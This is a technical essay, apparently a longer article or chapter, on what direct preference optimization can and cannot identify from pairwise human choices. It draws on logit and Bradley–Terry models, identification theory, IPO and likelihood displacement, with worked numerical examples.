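# What direct preference optimization can and cannot identify from pairwise choices

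## The choice model behind direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Someone reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Training on many such choices makes the model more likely to write the kind of response people chose. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which needs a second network to score responses and then reinforcement learning to raise the scores.

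*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example of a pairwise choice from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, the model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator picked GPT-4's answer. The record doesn't include how much better the annotator thought that answer was, or whether its accuracy, length or caution decided the choice.

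Training a model on these records requires an assumption about how choices arise. DPO's assumption is much older than language models, and economists have spent about fifty years working out what it does and doesn't let an analyst learn about people's preferences.

### Random utility and the logit formula

In a random utility model, option i gives a chooser the utility v(i) + ε(i), where v(i) is a systematic part and ε(i) is a random shock, and the chooser takes the option with the highest utility. With two options, the chooser picks option 1 whenever ε(2) is smaller than ε(1) + v(1) − v(2). How often that happens depends on the distribution of the shocks. The answer is unusually simple if they follow the Gumbel (or type I extreme value) distribution, under which a shock falls below c with probability exp(−exp(−c)).

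Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, works through the calculation. Write d for v(1) − v(2) and hold the first shock fixed at some value t. The second shock then falls below t + d with probability exp(−exp(−(t + d))). Now average over t, whose density is exp(−t) · exp(−exp(−t)). Substituting u = exp(−t) turns the average into the integral of exp(−u(1 + exp(−d))) over all positive u, and that integral equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)). So

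P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = exp(v(1)) / (exp(v(1)) + exp(v(2))).

The probability of choosing option 1 is σ(z), where z is the utility of option 1 minus the utility of option 2 and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing option 1 equal z. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

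Longer menus need little extra work, because the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is itself a Gumbel variable. Option 1 just has to beat the best of the rest, and its probability comes out as exp(v(1)) divided by the sum of exp(v(i)) over everything on offer. This is the multinomial logit formula. (It implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

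*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the two-option case to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it now carries their names. Each player has a positive strength, and a player's chance of winning is that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Written in terms of the logarithms of the strengths, this is the logit formula. Normally distributed shocks lead instead to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which has the normal distribution function in place of σ. Hamilton and colleagues note that in practice the two fitted models are usually very similar. Researchers who train models on preferences often use "link function" for the function that turns a utility difference into a choice probability. In statistics, the term refers to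 the inverse, the logit or the probit, which turns a probability back into a difference.

Hamilton and colleagues count more than twenty derivations of the Bradley–Terry formula, from axioms about choice to the playground game of conkers. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of how people choose, and researchers have long disagreed about this. The psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce, who built the early models, treated choice as random in itself, so that one person might choose differently on another day. The economist Daniel McFadden, whose 1974 paper made the logit model a standard tool in economics, treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). In Access Magazine,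 McFadden himself describes a distribution of tastes, with a tipping point at which people switch from one alternative to another.

A choice probability of 73% may describe people who each waver between two responses, or a group in which 73 out of 100 firmly prefer one response and 27 just as firmly prefer the other. If every annotator judges a pair only once, the two cases produce identical records of that pair.

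### Fitting a reward and then training a policy

In language model research, the systematic utility is called the reward and written r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. The older way of using the choice model is to estimate this reward and then train the language model on it.

Developers begin with a language model that they have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations. They sample pairs of responses from it and ask people to choose. Then they train an explicit reward model, typically the same language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number. The fitting method is maximum likelihood, which means picking the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, that amounts to minimizing the average of

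−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

A reward model incurs a loss of 0.31 on a pair if it scores the chosen response one unit above the rejected one, and a loss of 1.31 if it scores the chosen response one unit below. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it with this loss is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues point out. The features are numbers that the network computes from the prompt and the response. LLaMA 7B computes 4,096 of them.

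The second stage trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to each prompt. The reference policy π₀ is the fixed model that training starts from. For each prompt, the policy should maximize

(average of r(x, y) under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π moves probability onto responses that were rare under π₀. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

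Text is made of discrete tokens, so developers can't simply differentiate this objective through the sampled responses. They usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy slightly. PPO works, but it requires running several large networks at once and tuning many settings.

### Deriving the DPO loss

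The second stage has an exact solution in theory, which was already in the literature by 2023. Rafailov and colleagues added the step of inverting that solution to express the reward in terms of the policy.

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The policy should maximize the average, under π, of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization, of the average of

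log [ π(y) / ( π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. It doesn't, so divide it by its total, Z = the sum over y of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), and call the result πᵣ. The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ πᵣ) − log Z. Since Z doesn't involve π, only the divergence matters, and a divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore

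πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In words, multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescale.

The obstacle to using this directly is Z(x), which sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes in) and responses of 100 tokens, the sum has about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

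r(x, y) = β log( πᵣ(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The intractable term depends on the prompt and not on the response. The logit model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) cancels. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts this among the formulation's main advantages, since nobody has to estimate Z or fit a separate reward. What remains is a choice probability written entirely in terms of policies:

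P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = σ( β log[πᵣ(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[πᵣ(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] ).

Put a trainable policy π in the place of πᵣ, apply maximum likelihood as before, and the result is the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

This is the reward model's loss, except that DPO replaces r(x, y) with β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), the policy's implicit reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes the implicit reward as the reward for which the policy is already optimal.

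Suppose the South African question has only two possible answers, "Ramaphosa" with reward 1 and "Zuma" with reward 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and β is 1. The formula multiplies 0.2 by e to get 0.54, leaves 0.8 unchanged, and divides both by their total of 1.34. The optimal policy therefore answers "Ramaphosa" about 40% of the time and "Zuma" about 60%. Its implicit rewards are about 0.70 and −0.30. They differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do, and each is 0.30 below its true value because log Z is 0.30.

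The optimal policy still gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. The implicit reward depends on how far each response's probability moved from the reference, so the most likely response need not have the highest implicit reward. Judging what a DPO model "prefers" by what it usually writes therefore mixes the reward with the tendencies of the reference policy.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by σ(implicit reward of y⁻ − implicit reward of y⁺). At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. Later, the weight is large on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order and small on pairs it has learned. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that it could make the language model degenerate.

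They also proved that the substitution loses no generality if the policy can take any form. Every reward function differs from one of the implicit form only by a constant for each prompt, which affects neither the choice probabilities nor the optimal policy. The derivation also works for rankings of several responses, because Z(x) cancels there too. Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting.

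### Identification, estimation and misspecification

The DPO loss is a likelihood for a logit choice model, so econometricians' questions about such models apply directly to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces DPO back to McFadden's logit through models of choice over time.

Econometricians begin by asking whether a quantity is identified, meaning that its value would follow from unlimited data of the kind at hand. Here, such data would give every choice probability exactly. Lewbel (2018) stresses in *The Identification Zoo* that this question logically comes before estimation, because no method can converge on a quantity that even unlimited data leave undetermined. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) give the formal definition. Two parameter values are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of data, and a quantity is identified if it takes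 the same value at all observationally equivalent parameter values.

Heckman's version of the model allows one option's Gumbel shocks to run higher than the other's. In one world, for example, the first response has utility 1, the second has utility 0, and their shocks have the same distribution. In another world, both responses have utility 0, but the first response's shocks run higher by 1, perhaps because it is longer and hurried annotators tend to favour length. People choose the first response 73% of the time in both worlds, so no number of further choices between these two responses would tell the worlds apart. In this wider model, the utility gap is therefore not identified, but the sum of the gap and the shift is, since it equals 1 in both worlds.

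The ordinary logit model avoids this problem by assuming that the shift is zero. The log-odds measure utility only under that assumption, which can't be verified from the choices themselves. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, repeats a 1950 warning by Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl against specifying a model just so that the interesting quantities are identified. The warning applies to DPO, where the logit model is appealing in large part because it conveniently makes the constant cancel.

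Estimation from a finite sample is a separate problem. Suppose the standard assumptions hold and 73 of 100 people choose the first response. The estimated reward difference is 1, with a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 1.44. With ten thousand people, the interval would be about a tenth as wide.

Preference datasets seldom contain many labels for any one pair. In the Anthropic dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, each of the 170,000 transcripts ends in one pair of responses and one label. A policy flexible enough to treat every pair separately could always lower its loss by pushing the chosen response's implicit reward further above the rejected one's, without limit, even where the true difference is small. In practice, sharing parameters across prompts prevents this, along with early stopping and similar measures. The true difference may still be identified, but there are too few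 observations of it to estimate it well.

A model is misspecified when no value of its parameters reproduces the distribution of the data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls a Bradley–Terry model correctly specified if, for some reward, its formula gives the proportions in which the population actually chooses. DPO can be misspecified in two different ways.

The network may be too restricted. The derivation above let π be any distribution, but a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only some implicit rewards. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) use a deliberately tiny policy to show how serious this problem can be. The policy chooses among three responses, best, middle and worst, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. Its single parameter θ gives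 them probabilities proportional to exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1, respectively. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives them equal probability. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the middle and worst responses.

The middle response beats the worst 73% of the time, and to match that, DPO sets βθ to about 1. But the same θ that raises the middle response lowers the best one, so the middle response ends up with an implicit reward 2 units above the best. The fitted model predicts that people will choose the middle response over the best 88% of the time, when they actually do so 27% of the time. With β at 10, training slightly worsens the policy, lowering the average true reward of its output from 1 to about 0.97. The choices in this example follow a logit model exactly and the data are unlimited, so the error arises because the policy has only one parameter and would need to express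 two reward differences. Gopalan and colleagues prove that in such cases DPO finds the closest implicit reward the policy can express, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data, so a different mix of comparisons can yield a different ranking.

The choice model itself may also be wrong, in which case a bigger network doesn't help. Shirali and colleagues prove that when annotators have different rewards, the mixture of their choices may not follow any single logit model, even if each annotator follows the logit formula exactly.

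Anyone who uses a DPO model to infer what people want needs to know which of these problems is present, because the remedies differ. Suppose the implicit reward puts a long, cautious answer two units above a short one. If the sample was small, more choices of the same kind will correct the estimate. If annotators favour length for reasons unrelated to quality, more of the same data will make the estimate more precise, but it will still mix what they value with their bias towards length. Separating the two requires a different kind of data or a defensible assumption about the bias. If the policy can't express the true ranking, the choices may already contain the right answer, and the model is what needs to be examined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* takes the cautious view that training on preferences can produce a useful policy even if the learned reward doesn't measure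 anyone's welfare. A policy can do well in a head-to-head test on summaries and still be poor evidence about why people chose as they did.

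## What clean comparisons identify

Suppose all of DPO's assumptions hold: people choose by the logit formula, all annotators share the same rewards, and the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Suppose also that the data are unlimited. No real dataset comes close to this, but the ideal case sets an upper limit on what pairwise choices can reveal.

### Reward differences and the missing level

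Take one prompt with three responses, a, b and c, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0. People choose a over b 73% of the time, b over c 73% of the time, and a over c 88% of the time. The log-odds of these choices are 1, 1 and 2, which are exactly the reward differences. With a uniform reference policy and β at 1, the optimal policy and its implicit rewards are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
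| Policy | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Implicit reward | 0.69 | −0.31 | −1.31 |

The implicit rewards have the right differences, but each is 1.31 below the true reward. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would have produced the same choices, the same policy and the same implicit rewards. Gopalan and colleagues replace rewards of 2, 3 and 1 with 1, 2 and 0 in one of their proofs because the two sets imply identical choices. So the data identify only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, not their level.

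Fitting a Bradley–Terry model therefore requires fixing the level by convention. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, suggest making the strengths sum to one. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, make the logarithms of the strengths sum to zero. DPO's convention follows from the requirement that a policy's probabilities sum to one, which forces the average of exp(implicit reward/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy to equal one.

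The level of the implicit reward therefore depends on the reference policy. If the reference had given a, b and c probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the implicit rewards would have been 1.41, 0.41 and −0.59. Response b's reward would have changed from negative to positive even though people made the same choices. A positive implicit reward means only that the policy gives a response more probability than the reference does, so all three responses might still be terrible.

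### Rewards for different prompts

A second prompt has three responses with rewards of 12, 11 and 10. The choices between them look exactly like those for the first prompt. The data would be the same even if people were delighted with every answer to one prompt and disliked every answer to the other.

Bong and Rinaldo state the general rule that if nobody compares items from different groups, no amount of data can rank an item in one group against an item in another. In ordinary preference data, the responses to each prompt form such a group, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. The overall reward level for each prompt is therefore undetermined, which leaves 10,000 unknown levels in a dataset with 10,000 prompts.

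Each prompt's reward level is unknown, so a developer can't use the implicit reward to conclude that the model answers geography questions better than medical ones, or to decide which responses in a dataset to discard by applying one fixed cutoff. A developer can still compare two policies by their average reward on the same prompts, because each prompt's unknown level enters both averages and cancels.

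Comparing rewards across prompts would require annotators to compare answers to different prompts, for example by saying which of two answers is the better reply to its own question. Enough of these choices between two prompts would fix the difference between their levels. For 10,000 prompts, 9,999 such links could connect them all, leaving only one level undetermined for the whole dataset. The DPO loss would have to change to use these choices, because the term β log Z(x) cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. The analyst would have to fit an extra constant for each prompt.

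People might not answer such questions in the intended way. Someone might choose a mediocre answer to an urgent medical question over an excellent answer to a trivial one because the medical question matters more. An analyst could instead measure all rewards relative to a stock reply, such as "I don't know", but this assumes that the reply is equally good for every prompt. "I don't know" is a bad reply to a question about the South African president and a good one to a question about next year's share prices. Training a policy requires neither approach, because the reward level for each prompt doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

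### Chains of comparisons

Annotators don't have to compare every pair of responses to a prompt. If they compare a with b and b with c, the two reward differences add up to the difference between a and c. If each difference is 1, the logit model predicts that people would choose a over c 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two directly. With finite data, the sum is less certain than either difference. If each pair is compared 100 times, the 95% interval for each difference is about 1 ± 0.44, and the interval for their sum is about 2 ± 0.62.

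The method fails when no chain of comparisons connects two responses. Suppose annotators compare only a with b and c with a fourth response, d. Every value from 0 to 1 for the probability of choosing a over c then fits the data equally well, and Butler and Whelan call the fitted value "arbitrary". *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimizing the logistic loss recovers the true choice probabilities when the logit model holds, but the guarantee covers only the pairs that occur in the data. Recovering the probability for any other pair requires a chain of comparisons between its two responses, or an assumption that replaces the chain.

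### Pairs that always go the same way

With a finite number of choices, a connected chain doesn't guarantee that a finite reward difference fits best. If one annotator labels a pair once, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the fitted reward difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it. The same happens if a hundred annotators all agree on the pair.

In 1957, Lester Ford gave the exact condition for a finite estimate: however the responses are divided into two groups, some response in each group must have beaten some response in the other. If one group won every comparison against the other, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the groups grows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. A finite estimate exists, and is unique once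 the level is fixed, exactly when a path of arrows leads from every response to every other.

Butler and Whelan connect Ford's condition to separation in logistic regression, where some combination of the explanatory variables perfectly predicts the outcome. They show that, for any two responses a and c, the fitted probability that a beats c depends on the chains of wins between them. If chains run in both directions, it lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only from a to c, it is exactly 1, even if nobody compared the two. If no chain runs in either direction, it is arbitrary.

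In a small dataset, perfectly consistent choices can fail Ford's condition. Suppose annotators compare each pair among three responses once. If the results form an order, such as a over b, b over c and a over c, there is no finite estimate. The condition holds only when the results form a cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, and the estimate is then that all three responses are equally good.

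Unanimous verdicts quickly become rarer as each pair gets more labels. If the true choice probability is 73%, three annotators agree unanimously 41% of the time, and ten annotators 4% of the time. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), a finite estimate is guaranteed if the comparisons connect all the responses and every compared pair has at least one win each way. By that paper's bound, 50 labels on each of the three pairs with rewards 2, 1 and 0 would leave at most about a 1% chance of failing to meet this condition. Responses further apart in reward need more labels. Bong and Rinaldo note that a comparison carries less information about the reward difference when one side nearly always wins. By their formula, a choice between responses 4 units apart carries about a tenth as much information as a choice between responses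 1 unit apart.

In DPO, an infinite reward difference means that the rejected response should have probability zero. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this holds for every value of β, so even a large β can't hold the policy near the reference when annotators always choose the same response in a pair. The true probability of that choice may be only 80%, but if the few annotators who saw the pair all agreed, the best-fitting policy never writes the rejected response. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, add that a larger β can slow training's approach to this solution but doesn't change the solution.

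### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what DPO maximizes. When the logit model holds, DPO is equivalent to maximizing the average log-odds that the policy's response beats a response drawn from the dataset, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% increases them as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

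Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the win probability itself, which can't exceed one. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(s/β), where s is the response's Borda score, the probability that it beats an alternative drawn at random from the responses in the dataset. The loss that IPO minimizes on each recorded choice is

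( log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] − 1/(2β) )².

IPO pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a finite target of 1/(2β), whereas DPO always rewards a larger gap. With two responses, a uniform reference and unanimous choices for *a*, the probability of *a* under DPO is 1 whatever β is, while under IPO it is 62% when β is 1 and over 99% when β is 0.1. β therefore again controls how far the policy moves. In toy experiments with three consistently ordered responses, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO always converged to the winning response, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large.

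However, IPO no longer estimates the reward. In the earlier example, responses a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0. If the dataset samples them equally often, IPO's implicit rewards put a 0.20 above b and b 0.20 above c. If 80% of the sampled responses are c, and a and b make up 10% each, the gaps become 0.17 and 0.22. Both logit differences are 1 in either dataset. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the logit model holds, IPO ranks the responses correctly however the dataset samples them, although the sizes of the gaps change. When the model doesn't hold, no fixed way of sampling guarantees even that IPO ranks first a response that beats every other one in head-to-head choices.

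On real datasets with one label per pair, IPO sets the same target for every pair, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes. The target is an implicit reward advantage of one half, whether the preferred response is barely better than its rival or far better. This exaggerates small differences and shrinks large ones.

A policy can reach the target and still favour the rejected response, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. If the reference policy writes the rejected response 20 times as often as the chosen one and β is 0.5, a policy with zero IPO loss still writes the rejected response about 7 times as often.

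IPO is best understood as a way to keep the policy under control when data are thin, but its implicit reward depends on which alternatives were sampled. More broadly, researchers have struggled to show that changing the loss helps. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a study from the same year by Li, who tested 20 variants of DPO and found none better than the original after correcting for the number of comparisons.

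### Responses nobody compared

Separation concerns pairs with too few labels. Most responses have none at all, and for these neither DPO nor IPO sets a target.

Suppose annotators compare only a and b, and choose a two times out of three. The reference policy is uniform over a, b and c, and β is 1. DPO fits the data perfectly whenever the policy makes a twice as likely as b. The policies (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) both do this, so they have the same loss. Yet the first policy's implicit reward implies that people would choose c over a 33% of the time, while the second's implies 98%.

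The DPO loss contains no separate penalty for moving away from the reference, so it doesn't rule out a policy that puts 97% of its probability on c, a response nobody has judged. The derivation used the penalty to find the optimal policy for a given reward, and that step assumed a reward for every response, including c. When the reward of c is unknown, each possible value gives a different optimal policy, and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) is optimal if c happens to be very good. IPO has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a three-response example in which the dataset never includes one of the responses and infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes the loss as controlling the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not each probability.

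In practice, the training procedure picks one of the policies that fit. If the policy stores a separate score for each response and training starts from the reference, each step raises the score of a and lowers that of b by the same amount, and leaves that of c unchanged. Training then ends at about (0.45, 0.23, 0.32). This result depends on how the policy stores its scores and where training begins, and the choices don't support it over the other policies that fit. In a real network, a and b share parameters with c, so training on the pair can move the score of c anywhere.

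Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. They rewrite the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, as the sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often it wins, and the second keeps the policy near the reference. Standard DPO computes both terms from the labelled pairs alone, so the second term doesn't change when the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair rise or fall by the same amount. Because the second term doesn't depend on preference labels, their fix can extend it to every response.

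To keep the computation manageable, Guo and colleagues group all the responses outside the dataset into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses. With the full term, and provided a solution exists, the policy multiplies the reference probability of every unlabelled response by the same constant. Responses that win more than half the time get a larger factor, and those that win less than half get a smaller one. The policy (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) no longer qualifies. This is a reasonable default, but it assumes that unlabelled responses are about average, when what people would think of them is still unknown.

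### Why chosen responses can become less likely

Because the loss depends only on ratios, it can fall steadily while the chosen responses become less likely, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. Researchers have observed this many times. For example, *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses dropped dramatically after DPO, on test data as well as training data. The drop also seems to persist. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes.

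Some drops in a preferred response's probability are correct. In the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, people usually choose b over c, yet the optimal policy lowers the probability of b from 0.333 to 0.245 because a is better still. Winning one comparison shows that a response is better than one rival, which may be poor. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that a training step raises a response's probability only if the response truly wins more often than the current model predicts. A drop is a problem when the probability moves to worse responses, and the loss doesn't prevent that when most responses are unlabelled.

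*Unintentional Unalignment* calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In some of its experiments, the responses that gained probability meant the opposite of the chosen one. This happened even when the researchers trained on a single prompt with one-token responses, so the complexity of long texts can't be the whole explanation. In mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct, the probability that the chosen response loses is especially likely to go to wrong answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at such tasks.

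Fisch and colleagues use a simple policy that draws each word of a response independently to show how training can make a good response less likely. Suppose the vocabulary is "yes", "no", "it" and "is", all equally likely at first, and responses are three words long. People prefer "yes it is" to "no it is". The two differ only in their first word, so training makes "yes" more common and "no" less common. When the log-probability of "yes" is 2 higher than that of "it" or "is", and that of "no" is 2 lower, "yes it is" is about 55 times as likely as "no it is", and the loss is very low if β is 1. But the probability of "yes it is" has fallen from 1.6% to 0.9%, while that of "yes yes yes" has risen from 1.6% to 47%. Fisch and colleagues prove that probability in such a model moves to strings made up entirely of the words that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. *A Zeroth-Order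 Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* attributes to several studies the finding that pairs of similar responses contribute most to displacement. The example fits that finding, although real language models don't draw words independently.

Researchers disagree about the main mechanism in large models. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* summarizes several proposals. Ren and Sutherland, for example, argue that lowering the probability of the rejected response dominates training and concentrates probability on whichever token was already most likely. These proposals explain which of the many well-fitting policies training reaches. They are compatible with the point about identification, which explains why so many policies fit.

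The usual remedies change the loss. The training setup in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* includes a term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, which largely suppressed the decline. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO* changes the penalty so that it tightens when the chosen response loses probability, which cut the share of continued declines from 99.63% to 4.21%. Both remedies rely on the chosen response being worth keeping. It often is, but knowing only that it beat another response isn't enough to establish this.

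### One pair per prompt

Most preference datasets fall far short of the conditions described so far, because they have one pair of responses per prompt and often one label for that pair. Fisch and colleagues consider a policy with enough parameters to treat every response separately. If no response is chosen in one pair and rejected in another, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every chosen response keeps some probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can then go to text that isn't in the dataset.

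DPO works as well as it does because real policies can't treat every response separately. A network that learns from one prompt to prefer accurate answers will probably prefer them for other prompts too. Almost all responses are outside the dataset, and everything a trained model implies about them comes from this kind of generalization. In econometric terms, the restrictions built into the network identify what the data alone cannot. Such restrictions were harmful in the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, where one parameter had to express two reward differences, but with one pair per prompt, DPO has to rely on some restriction.

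Pukdee and colleagues use two quantities to describe how well the pairs in a dataset determine the rewards that a given model can express. The margin of a pair is the difference between its two true rewards. A large margin makes the order easy to learn, because even a sizeable error in the estimated difference won't reverse it. Connectivity measures whether the compared pairs constrain the rewards elsewhere. For any two reward functions that the model could express, there is a ratio of how much they disagree about the reward differences in the compared pairs to how much they disagree across the responses in the test set. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take.

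A connectivity of zero means that two reward functions can agree on all the training pairs and still disagree about the test responses, as the implicit rewards of (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) do. If the model has a separate reward for each response, connectivity is a standard measure of how well the comparisons link the responses, and it is zero when no chain of comparisons connects some of them. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, connectivity depends on whether the responses within pairs differ along every combination of features. For example, if both responses in every pair are in the same language, no number of pairs will reveal the weight people put on language.

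Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs that the fitted reward puts in the right order. For any threshold k, when the model can express the true reward,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · complexity / (k² · connectivity).

D is a constant. The complexity term grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks as the number of training pairs increases. More data can offset low connectivity unless the connectivity is zero.

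Experiments tested these ideas on artificial data, with 16 items and a small neural network as the true reward. Spacing the rewards evenly, without changing their order, made the fitted model much more accurate when training pairs were few, but the advantage shrank as the number of pairs grew. Connectivity was low and accuracy was poor when the rejected responses were almost always terrible or almost always excellent. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and choosing the rejected responses to maximize connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

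For a more realistic test, they trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. Each model was a weighted sum of features computed by Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all four on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, using labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
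| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins of the four datasets, but a model trained on it beat models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose pairs are less connected to the test set. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low connectivity of those two datasets to their emphasis on safety, which the test prompts don't share. UltraFeedback, which has less connectivity than SHP but larger margins, gave the best result.

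Four datasets are too few to separate the two effects, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test. HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF without any gain in accuracy. The true margins are unknown, so the margins here come from the fitted rewards, and their size depends on the scale of the reward as well as on how far apart the responses are. Connectivity is the more practical measure because it doesn't require knowing the true reward. A developer choosing between datasets can compute it for the prompts the model will face.

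## Setting the scale of the reward

Pairwise choices determine neither the level of the reward nor its unit. People with a weak preference who choose carefully can produce the same fitted gap of 1 between two responses as people with a strong preference who choose carelessly.

### The noise scale

In the random utility model, let the shocks vary in size. Option i now gives the chooser utility v(i) + T · ε(i), where ε(i) is the same standard Gumbel shock as before and T is the noise scale. Dividing every utility by T doesn't change which option comes out highest, so

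P(1 over 2) = σ( (v(1) − v(2)) / T ).

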